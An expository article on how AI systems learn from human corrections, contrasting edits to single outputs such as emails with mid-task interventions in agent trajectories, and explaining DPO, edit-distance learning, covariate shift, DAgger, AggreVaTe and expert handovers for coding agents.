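# How Correcting an Agent's Trajectory Differs from Correcting a Single Output

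## Corrections, outputs and trajectories

A correction is feedback that supplies a better alternative to something an AI system did, or at least a direction of improvement. Some corrections apply to a single output, which is a finished response. For example, a person might read a whole draft email the system has written and rewrite the second paragraph. Other corrections apply to an agent, a system that carries out a task through many successive actions, while it is still working. A person might step in when a robot arm is halfway to the table with a cup, or when a program that writes software has already edited three files. The person must decide when to step in as well as what to change, and the agent has to carry on from wherever the person leaves off. The learner is the agent or model in training, and the supervisor is whoever corrects it.

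Both situations are routine in programming. A coding agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text) with tools for reading and editing files and running commands. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. They counted one user message and everything the agent does in reply as a turn. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished. The pushback count includes bare rejections and reports that something failed, which are not corrections in the strict sense. Developers who log their sessions in public are also early adopters, and the rates may well differ among other users.

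### States, actions and policies

The vocabulary for describing agents comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn behaviour from rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. At each step the agent is in a *state*, the situation in which it chooses. It takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. For a robot arm, the state may be the joint positions and velocities, and the action may be the torques applied at the joints. For a language-model agent, the state is the interaction history so far, meaning the request, the files it has opened, the commands it has run and their output. Strictly speaking, this history is only what the agent has observed. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning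 for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the agent's observations from the full state of the world, which includes files the agent has never opened.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. In symbols, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A neural network usually computes it, and training adjusts the network's parameters. When the agent follows its policy from the start of a task to the end, the result is a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions it went through:

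$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$$

The *objective* is what the person wants achieved. Researchers often model it as a reward function $R(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The return of a trajectory adds these numbers up:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In a coding task the reward might be zero at every step except the last, where it is 1 if the tests pass.

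A person rarely has such a function to hand over, so much of the work on corrections treats the objective as hidden and tries to infer it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. They write the person's reward as

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

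Here $\phi$ is a list of features of the behaviour, such as how upright the cup is and how close it is to the table. The weights $\theta$, which the person knows but the robot does not, measure how much each feature matters to the person. The last term penalises the effort $u_h$ that the person spends pushing the arm.

A *value function* estimates future return. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent keeps following policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. In the coding task, with no discounting, $V_\pi(s)$ is the probability that the agent will pass the tests. If $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is lower than $V_\pi(s)$, action $a$ is worse than what the policy does on average in that state.

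### Between ratings and demonstrations

Corrections fall between two more familiar kinds of feedback, ratings or comparisons and full demonstrations. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes feedback on *how well* the agent did, such as a rating or comparison, from corrections, which show *how to improve*. After a low score, the learner still has to find the better behaviour by itself. In a full demonstration, the person performs the entire task and the learner's own attempt plays no part. In a correction, the person changes part of what the learner did. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, sort human judgments of robots similarly, by what the person sees and gives back. A person may see two trajectories and name the better one, see one trajectory and score each moment of it, or watch the robot live and take over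 with the right action.

Corrections also differ in timing. Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" only for a change made after the agent has acted, and call a change made during the action an "intervention". Others, including Losey and colleagues, also call a push in mid-task a correction. The wider usage is more convenient, and treats an intervention as a correction made while the agent is still acting. Timing affects what the learner has to work with. When a person corrects a finished output, there are two complete versions, the original and the improved one. After an intervention there is a single trajectory, partly the agent's and partly the person's, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the uncorrected version can only be estimated. An emergency stop provides even less information, because it doesn't suggest an alternative action.

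How people correct a system's work varies widely from one system to another. They correct a text by rewriting it. The closest formal model of this is coactive learning, in which a system repeatedly proposes a solution and the user may improve on it.

A person can correct a robot arm by pushing it. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm yields but returns to its original plan as soon as the person lets go. A person who wants the mug lower must keep pushing. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about $\theta$, so the robot changes how it does the rest of the task.

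An operator can also take over by remote control. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a study of robots with dexterous hands, provides a full takeover for substantial recoveries and a "copilot" mode in which the policy stays in charge and the operator adds small adjustments. The system trains on the commands that the robot executed, so in copilot mode the policy learns to imitate actions that were partly its own.

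With a coding agent, the correction is often just a message. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) models this as an intervention $u_m$ at a control point $c_m$, after which the agent produces a modified trajectory $\tau'$. Unlike a takeover, a message replaces none of the agent's actions. It becomes part of the interaction history, and therefore of the state, and the agent still chooses every later action itself in response to it.

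Corrections also vary in how exact they are. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2025) separates *absolute* corrections, which give the action to take, from *relative* ones, which give only a direction. If the robot's action was $a^r$ and the person indicates direction $h$, a common method sets the target action to $a^h = a^r + e h$, where $e$ is a small step size chosen by the designer. When the person indicates "further left", the designer is therefore guessing how much further.

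The supervisor can also be a model. In *DTDD* (2026), a teacher model takes over from a student model partway through a task. Such a teacher is usually stronger than the student, but in one rebuilt shopping environment it scored below students that had trained without takeovers. Experiments of this type are cheap to run at scale, but they only provide evidence about corrections from models. People's corrections may have different effects.

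### Three ways of training

Imitation trains the learner to copy. Given a state $s$ and the supervisor's action $a^h$, the training procedure lowers the loss

$$\ell = -\log \pi(a^h \mid s)$$

which is small when the policy already gives $a^h$ a high probability. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. For language models the usual name is supervised fine-tuning, and the data are prompts with responses that people (or other models) have written. The method is simple and the data can be ready before training begins. Its weakness, which Li and colleagues stress, is that it treats the supervisor's action as an exact target even when the supervisor was clumsy or another action would have done equally well.

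Learning from preference pairs needs only a judgment that one behaviour is better than another. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in return into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = R(A) - R(B), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two trajectories and $d$ is the lead of $A$ over $B$ in return.

If two trajectories are equally good, each is preferred with probability one half, while a trajectory with a return higher by 2 is preferred with probability about 0.88. One can fit a reward function to many such judgments and then train a policy to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward function and trains the policy directly on the pairs. But a pair ranks only two actions, so a policy can respect the preference and still put much of its probability on poor actions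 that nobody compared.

In reinforcement learning the learner acts first and finds out afterwards how well it went. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, describe the change this makes to the training loop for language models: the model has to generate responses, something has to score them, and only then can the optimizer use them. The oldest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, moves the policy's parameters in the direction

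$$(R - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, commonly the value function. If the return beat the baseline, the action becomes more likely, and if it fell short, less likely. Imitation uses the same gradient with two changes: the action is the supervisor's, and its weight is always 1. Imitation therefore has no way to tell the learner that an action was bad, except by showing another one. Reinforcement learning has, provided that the return reflects the action in question.

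### Why a long text is not yet a trajectory of this kind

A single output can be treated as one step or as many, so the number of steps doesn't distinguish outputs from trajectories. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In the terms above, Cheng and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the next state as the same text with that token added. A two-page letter is thus a sequence of hundreds of actions. The entire response can also be treated as one action, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the two views are compatible. Zhang and colleagues take the whole-response view when they describe conventional preference training as a decision problem with a horizon of 1, which starts at a prompt and ends when the model has answered.

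An agent's trajectory differs from a single output because the environment responds between actions. When a model writes a letter, each token it adds fully determines the next state, but when an agent runs a command, the next state contains an error message, a list of files or a test result that the policy did not write and may not have predicted. An early action can therefore change what the agent sees later, and sometimes what it can still do. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues treat one round of interaction, rather than one token, as the basic action, and they mark which tokens in the record came from the agent so that training does not credit it with the environment's text.

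The supervisor can also intervene partway through a trajectory, when the agent may already have done something it cannot undo, such as spilling coffee. Even in software, where much is reversible, somebody has to notice which changes need undoing. The timing matters little when a reader stops a chatbot mid-sentence, because deleting the last few words restores the earlier state.

### A coding agent in ten steps

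Suppose that a coding agent has to fix a failing test. It gets there in ten steps, with help.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Runs the test and reads the error |
| 2 | Agent | Searches the project for the relevant code |
| 3 | Agent | Edits the wrong file |
| 4–6 | Agent | Makes further changes that build on the edit in step 3 |
| 7 | Person | Undoes the changes from steps 3 to 6 |
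| 8 | Person | Fixes the fault in the right file |
| 9 | Agent | Adapts another function to the fix |
| 10 | Agent | Runs the test, which passes |

Control passes to the person between steps 6 and 7 and back to the agent between steps 8 and 9. These two points are the control boundaries.

The example is invented, but the mistakes in it are common. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) discusses a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong path after its own search had located the file. The agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had inspected source code that contained it. Developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) said they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they asked for.

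Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. In 11.56% of the episodes the agent had misread the codebase or the state of the system, and in 26.95% it had misread what the developer wanted. A language model sorted the episodes, and human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. The count includes only objections that developers typed, so it omits cases where a developer says nothing and edits the code directly, as the person does in steps 7 and 8.

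Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe an almost exact counterpart in robotics, where a robot misses a mug, an operator takes over by remote control, and the robot then resumes and finishes the job. They count this as an assisted episode even though the robot finished autonomously, and they want the log to preserve all three segments, the reason for the takeover, and both the proposed and the executed actions. By the same rule, the passing test in step 10 is an assisted success.

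If the agent had delivered one finished patch instead, the person would have read it, seen that it changed the wrong file and written a better one, giving the learner two answers to the same request. The ten-step record is harder to use. From step 4 onwards the agent was building on its own mistake, in states that a log of competent work would rarely contain (the problem of covariate shift). The person took over at step 7, but that timing does not identify step 3 as the fault (the problem of credit assignment). The final pass does not identify it either. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slipping grasp that a person rescues, where crediting the success to the whole trajectory can reinforce the action that needed correcting. The agent completed steps 9 and 10 itself, but it started them from a project that the person had just repaired, so the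 record cannot show whether it would have recovered from step 6 without help.

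## How a correction to a single output is learned from

Suppose someone asks a writing assistant to tell a colleague that a report is running late. The assistant drafts "Dear Priya, I regret to inform you that the report will be late." The person changes this to "Hi Priya, the report will be late. Expect it Thursday." and sends it. The log holds the request $x$, the draft $y$ and the edited version $y'$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a developer can train on this record.

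### Three uses of one edit

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate the edited email. The loss is $-\log \pi(y' \mid x)$, where $x$ is the request and $y'$ is the edited email. The draft doesn't appear in the loss, so the model learns from the edited email just as it would if the person had written it from scratch.

The developer can also treat the edit as a preference. The person took the trouble to change $y$ into $y'$, so $y'$ is presumably better. DPO then lowers

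$$\ell_{\text{prefer}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it was when it wrote the draft, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The loss falls when training raises the edited email's probability, relative to the reference policy, more than it raises the draft's. The person has less to do than in imitation, because the edited email only has to be better than the draft.

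The remaining option is to measure how much the person had to change. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The email to Priya needed one word substituted ("Dear" to "Hi"), six deleted and three inserted, for a distance of 10, or 0.77 per word of the draft. The developer fits a model that predicts this distance from a request and a draft, then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write drafts with a low predicted distance. The distance indicates that the draft was poor, but not that "Hi" was part of the remedy.

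### Preferences written in words

All three methods change the model's parameters, which is expensive to do separately for every user. An earlier approach leaves the parameters alone and tries to put the user's taste into words. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call the general framework PRELUDE and their algorithm for it CIPHER. For each new request, CIPHER works as follows:

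1. It searches the history for the most similar past requests and retrieves the preferences that it inferred from them.
2. The language model merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and writes its response with that description in the prompt.
3. The user edits the response. If the edit distance is below a threshold, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.
4. If the distance is above the threshold, CIPHER asks the language model which preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer.

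The user can read the stored descriptions and change them. Later systems derive lasting rules for agents from corrections in a similar way.

GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user in the main experiments, which ran for 200 rounds. The simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on a document's source, such as short bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. The assistant was never told the source. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. On summaries, this closed only about 37% of the gap between that assistant and one that knew the true preferences; on emails, it closed about 78%. Another baseline inferred a single preference from the first rounds and applied it to every document. Its summaries needed more editing than those of the assistant that learned nothing,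 so generalising a correction too widely can do harm even in this simple setting.

Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks with people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority favoured CIPHER over the best competing method in 73.3% of them. Three other people edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers assigned. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 76.7% of those written using the assigned preference itself. These people were checking texts against a stated style, so the result provides little evidence about whether CIPHER can learn someone's own taste.

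### Comparing the three uses

Misra and colleagues took over the PRELUDE tasks to compare the ways of training on edits. Their protocol has two phases. The learner first trains on a log of requests, drafts and edits. It then answers a series of new requests, the user edits each answer, and the total edit cost is the learner's score. The target is the policy $\pi_\star$ that minimises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

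where $c(x,y)$ is the expected edit cost of response $y$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's responses differ from those of the reference. The second term therefore penalises the policy for moving far from the reference.

To prove anything about learning from edits, one has to assume something about how people edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$. The main assumption is a "balance equation":

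$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose that when the best policy is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, the user is three times as likely to edit $y$ into $y'$ as $y'$ into $y$. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences then follows, with the difference in expected edit cost replacing the difference in return, which justifies using DPO on edits. A further assumption is that the user has at least probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best response.

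Under these assumptions, editing moves the assistant's texts towards the best policy, but only part of the way:

$$\lVert \pi_{\text{edited}} - \pi_\star \rVert \le (1-\gamma)\, \lVert \pi_{\text{ref}} - \pi_\star \rVert$$

Distance here means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses. If the reference policy starts at a distance of 0.8 from $\pi_\star$ and $\gamma$ is 0.25, the edited texts may still be 0.6 away from it. Imitation learns to reproduce the edited texts, so a larger log helps the learner match them more closely but doesn't bring it closer to $\pi_\star$.

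The guarantees for the other two methods have no such floor, but they depend on what the log covers. DPO needs recorded pairs that distinguish good candidate policies from bad ones. Learning from cost needs a reference policy that already writes good responses reasonably often, and a cost that is simple to predict. Imitation is therefore the natural choice when users fix drafts thoroughly, DPO when they improve drafts only a little but the pairs are informative, and learning from cost when neither condition holds and the cost function is simple. The theorems suggest this ranking but don't prove it, because they give sufficient amounts of data and a method might need far less.

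In the experiments, the assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 3 32B simulated the user. A "strong" user edited the draft to satisfy every hidden preference, while a "weak" user edited for only a few of them each time. The training logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from one kind of user. Testing always used the strong user on 200 requests. The figures are average edit distances per token of the draft, so lower is better.

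| Training method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among policies during the test | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation helped a great deal on summaries when the log came from the strong user and hardly at all when it came from the weak one. On emails, DPO did better than imitation with either log. But on summaries, DPO with the strong user's log did worse than no training, and its guarantee, which does not depend on $\gamma$, doesn't explain why. The DPO models tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, and Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetitions before scoring.

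Adding the two losses together gave the best summaries by a wide margin, but on emails with the weak user's log it was barely better than no training. The last row of the table shows a more cautious strategy, which keeps the separately trained policies and decides between them as edits come in. At round $t$ it uses the policy with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

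where $C$ is the total edit cost the policy has run up so far, $N$ is the number of times it has had a turn, and $\alpha$ sets how much to explore. A policy with few turns gets a larger discount and so another chance. Misra and colleagues prefer this strategy because its worst shortfall from the best method was the smallest, at 0.159. The summed loss came to 0.161, which is no real difference with three runs per setting. The pattern held when Llama 3.3 70B played the user at test time.

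Misra and colleagues did not run the method that learns from edit cost, because it is hard to implement. In their experiments, they used edit cost only to choose between policies. No person edited the texts, so it remains unclear whether real users behave more like the strong user or the weak one.

### Why an edit is imperfect evidence

People may well resemble the weak user, since they edit a text because they need it for something and stop when it is good enough. In PRELUDE, the simulated user edits a response only if it isn't satisfactory. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) object in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* that if the user accepts both, a response that meets 65% of the user's preferences can't be distinguished from one that meets them all. The theory of learning from slight improvements assumes only that the edited version is somewhat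 better than the draft.

An unedited draft may not be good enough. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. A training log would record no edits for each of these drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at a hospital that had introduced such drafts kept about 86% of a draft when they used one. They chose which drafts to use, so the figure reflects both real approval and a reluctance to rewrite.

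The draft also influences what the editor writes. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give an example in which an assistant summarises an encyclopedia article about hot dogs. The assistant has wrongly inferred that the user likes a question-and-answer style, so its summary opens with "What is a hot dog?" The user, again a language model, wants a style for young children. It edits the summary to call a hot dog a "yummy snack" but keeps all four of the draft's questions. When the same simulated user summarises the article from scratch, it writes two plain paragraphs with no questions.

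All three uses of the edit fail here. Imitation trains the model to produce the question-and-answer format as part of the target. Both texts in the preference pair have the format, so the comparison doesn't penalize it, and neither does the edit distance. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues solve the problem in their benchmark by having the user write a separate version without seeing the draft. This removes the draft's influence, but it also turns the correction into a full demonstration, which is more work for a real user.

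The hot dog summary is a single example with a simulated editor, but people show the same tendency. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), Do, Mirani and colleagues asked 30 novices to write audio descriptions of videos for blind and low-vision audiences, both from scratch and from AI drafts of differing quality. Better drafts saved time, and worse ones led to more deletion and rewriting. But the existing wording could anchor the novices' edits, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies. The amount of editing, and therefore the edit cost, also depends on the editor. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. On average they edited the human-written abstracts more heavily, but those with doctoral degrees did more editing on the AI-written ones.

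Another weakness of edit distance is that it counts changes without regard to their meaning. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a model write two haikus about hot dogs from the same instruction, and then one plain sentence. The haikus were 17 edits apart, but one of them was only 16 edits from the plain sentence.

Finally, the person may use information that the model was not given. Nothing in the request indicated that Priya would get the report on Thursday. A model that imitates the edited email learns to promise a delivery date whether or not it has been given one. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI system had drafted notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's input does not support. To study the effect on training, they had a language model edit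 drafts of hospital summaries to match what clinicians had actually written. Three small models trained on these edits came closer to the clinicians' summaries but also made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Reversing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of the damage and preserved much of the improvement.

### What the single-output case takes for granted

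Despite these faults, an edited email is still convenient to learn from. This depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail in a task with many steps.

1. The person sees the whole output before correcting it. Priya's colleague read the draft to the end. Someone who stops a coding agent after six steps has not seen the seventh, and has to guess whether the agent was about to notice its own mistake.
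2. The correction does not alter what the learner does next. In the protocol of Misra and colleagues, every request comes from the same distribution, whatever the assistant wrote earlier and however the user edited it. The assistant may answer the next request better after training, but the correction has no influence on what that request is. A coding agent that resumes after a person's repair works on files that the person has just changed.
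3. The fault lies inside the text shown. Comparing the draft with the edited version picks out every word that the person changed, even if the reason for the change is unclear. With an agent, the person may repair damage at step 7 that began with a wrong edit at step 3, or with a file that the agent never opened.
4. Timing plays little part. The record consists of $x$, $y$ and $y'$, and all three training signals come out the same whether the person edited the email at once or after lunch. While an agent is acting, a delay of a minute can mean several more changes to undo, and the moment at which the person steps in may itself be a clue to what went wrong.

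## Why the learner must be corrected on states it reaches itself

After its wrong edit at step 3, the coding agent in the ten-step example reached states that a competent supervisor's demonstrations rarely include. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches itself is called *covariate shift*.

Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states an agent visits when it follows policy $\pi$, averaged over the steps of the task, and let $\pi^*$ be the supervisor's policy. Imitating full demonstrations teaches the learner to agree with the supervisor on states from $d_{\pi^*}$, but when the learner acts alone under its own policy $\pi$, its states come from $d_\pi$. For a writing assistant that answers separate email requests, the two distributions are the same.

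### How mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the two bounds from which most later work starts. Suppose that a task takes $T$ steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. The learner has trained on demonstrations, and in the states that the supervisor visits it picks a different action with average probability $\varepsilon$. Then

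$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

As long as the learner has agreed with the supervisor at every step, it is in a state that the demonstrations cover. At a typical step, the chance that it first disagrees is at most about $\varepsilon$. After that, nothing guarantees how it behaves, so the bound uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and adds at most $T$ to the total cost, so the bound is $T \times \varepsilon \times T$.

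If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound on the extra loss is 100, which is the maximum possible loss, so the bound rules nothing out. Actual losses can be smaller. A learner that errs with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers has a 63% chance of going wrong within 100 steps, and it loses about 37 steps on average. On a 10-step task, the same learner would lose only about half a step, so making the task ten times longer makes the loss about seventy times larger.

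The other bound starts from the learner's own states. Suppose that the learner disagrees with the supervisor with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that it visits itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u \varepsilon T$$

To prove this, let the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the supervisor for the rest. The expected cost is $J(\pi^*)$ at $t = 0$ and $J(\pi)$ at $t = T$. Each time $t$ goes up by one, the learner takes over one more action, and the supervisor still takes all the later ones. This changes the cost only if the learner would act differently from the supervisor, which happens with average probability $\varepsilon$ and then adds at most $u$. Over all $T$ increases, the expected cost therefore rises by at most $u\varepsilon T$.

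With the same numbers, $\varepsilon T = 1$, so the extra cost is at most $u$. If a competent programmer could undo any of the agent's wrong edits in three steps, then $u = 3$ and the bound falls from 100 to 3. But if the agent can delete the only copy of a database at the start of the task, $u$ may be close to 100, and the new bound is no better than the old one. Correcting the learner on its own states therefore helps most when mistakes can be repaired in a few steps.

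In the two bounds, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on different states. An error rate of 1% is harder to achieve on the learner's own states, because these include states it reached by making mistakes. The learner also can't collect those states in advance, because they change whenever its policy does.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

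1. The supervisor performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy.
3. For each state that the learner visited, the supervisor gives the action they would have taken there. These actions are only labels, and nobody carries them out.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, old and new.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The designer keeps the policy that does best in validation runs.

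In the early rounds, a poor learner may spend most of its time in states that a better one would never see. The designer can therefore let the supervisor act part of the time. In round $i$ the trajectories come from the mixture

$$\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$$

where $\hat\pi_i$ is the learner's current policy and $\beta_i$ is the supervisor's share. The theory requires the average of the $\beta_i$ to approach zero as the rounds go on.

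The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a choice in each round before seeing how good it was. Each round of DAgger measures how often the current policy disagrees with the supervisor on the states that policy visits. If the loss function is strongly convex, retraining on all the data is a "no-regret" strategy, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, and its loss is measured on the states it visits itself, as the bound $u\varepsilon T$ requires. With enough data per round and on the order of $uT$ rounds, DAgger produces a policy with an extra cost of at most $u\varepsilon_N T$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem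 is only a guide for them.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off. A human supervisor gave the correct steering for each recorded image. With plain imitation, more demonstration laps did not improve the driving, because the supervisor's laps were much alike and included few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each.

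In Super Mario Bros. the supervisor was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained on its demonstrations often got stuck right up against one. DAgger collected those states for training, which taught the learner to get out of them. A third test, on handwriting recognition, is closer to a single output. The learner read each word letter by letter, and its earlier guesses affected later ones only through one feature, the previous letter. Here DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. Covariate shift is a smaller problem when the learner's actions barely change what it sees next.

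Step 3 is awkward for a person because they have to say how they would steer while the kart does something else. HG-DAgger, a later variant, records the person's actions only while they are driving.

### AggreVaTe

DAgger treats all disagreements alike. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the supervisor drives straight on, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that only tries to maximise agreement might learn to drive off the cliff.

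Their alternative, AggreVaTe (for "aggregate values to imitate"), measures what an action costs. For each training example:

1. The designer picks a random time $t$, and the learner performs the task up to that point.
2. The agent takes one exploratory action $a$ in the current state $s$.
3. The supervisor takes over and completes the task.
4. The system records $(s, t, a, \hat{Q})$, where $\hat{Q}$ is the cost from the exploratory action to the end.

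The learner then trains to choose actions with a low $\hat{Q}$. An action that leaves even the supervisor unable to avoid the cliff gets a high $\hat{Q}$. The factor $u$ disappears from the guarantee because the loss already accounts for how much harm each mistake does.

Collecting this information takes a lot of supervision, because each trajectory yields the cost of only one action and the supervisor has to finish the task every time. The recorded cost can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that whoever finishes the task is as capable as the supervisor. Ross and Bagnell imagine two roads to the same goal, a short one between cliffs and a long safe one. A supervisor who can drive the short road records a low cost for turning onto it, so a learner that can't drive it will take it anyway and eventually fall.

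### Handing over halfway through a coding task

A language-model agent's state includes everything it has written so far, so two approaches to a task produce different states even if neither contains a mistake. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured the resulting drift. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two learners trained to imitate it 50 times on ten programming problems, and converted each partial history into a vector with a text-embedding model. The distance between the learners' histories and Claude's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. This distance also reflects differences in style, so it does not show how much of the drift was harmful.

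Applying DAgger directly to such agents takes a lot of compute. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that the supervisor model would have to process the history afresh at every step. The agent would also never carry out the supervisor's suggested actions, so they would produce no finished program to test.

On-policy expert corrections avoid both problems with a single handover. The learner starts the task, and at a turn drawn at random from the first 30, a supervisor model takes over and finishes it. The supervisor receives the learner's history, reformatted for the supervisor's use, but is not told that another model produced it. Lauffer and colleagues then keep only the trajectories that pass all the tests. They also mask the learner's steps, so those steps stay in the history but the learner does not train to reproduce them. The handover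 resembles AggreVaTe's, but this method trains the learner to copy the supervisor's actions and has no exploratory action or recorded cost.

The experiments used learners with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B). Both had already trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories. The supervisor was another 32B model for the 7B learner and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the 32B learner. One baseline trained on trajectories that the supervisor completed from the start, and another on trajectories that the learner completed alone, with the same filters.

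The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check the agent's fix. Compared with training on full supervisor trajectories, the corrections brought relative gains of about 14% at 7B and 13% at 32B. After training on a mix of 961 corrected and 961 full trajectories, the 32B learner scored 39.0%, solving 23 more tasks than it did after training on 2,000 full trajectories. Adding more full trajectories to the mix raised the score to 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 full trajectories alone. In early experiments, training on either kind of data alone did worse than training on the mixture.

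Training on the learner's own successful trajectories helped the 7B model little, if at all, and seriously harmed the 32B model. Lauffer and colleagues' ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, suggest why.

| Training | 7B learner, SWE-bench Lite | 32B learner, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Corrections, full method | 17% | 40.0% |
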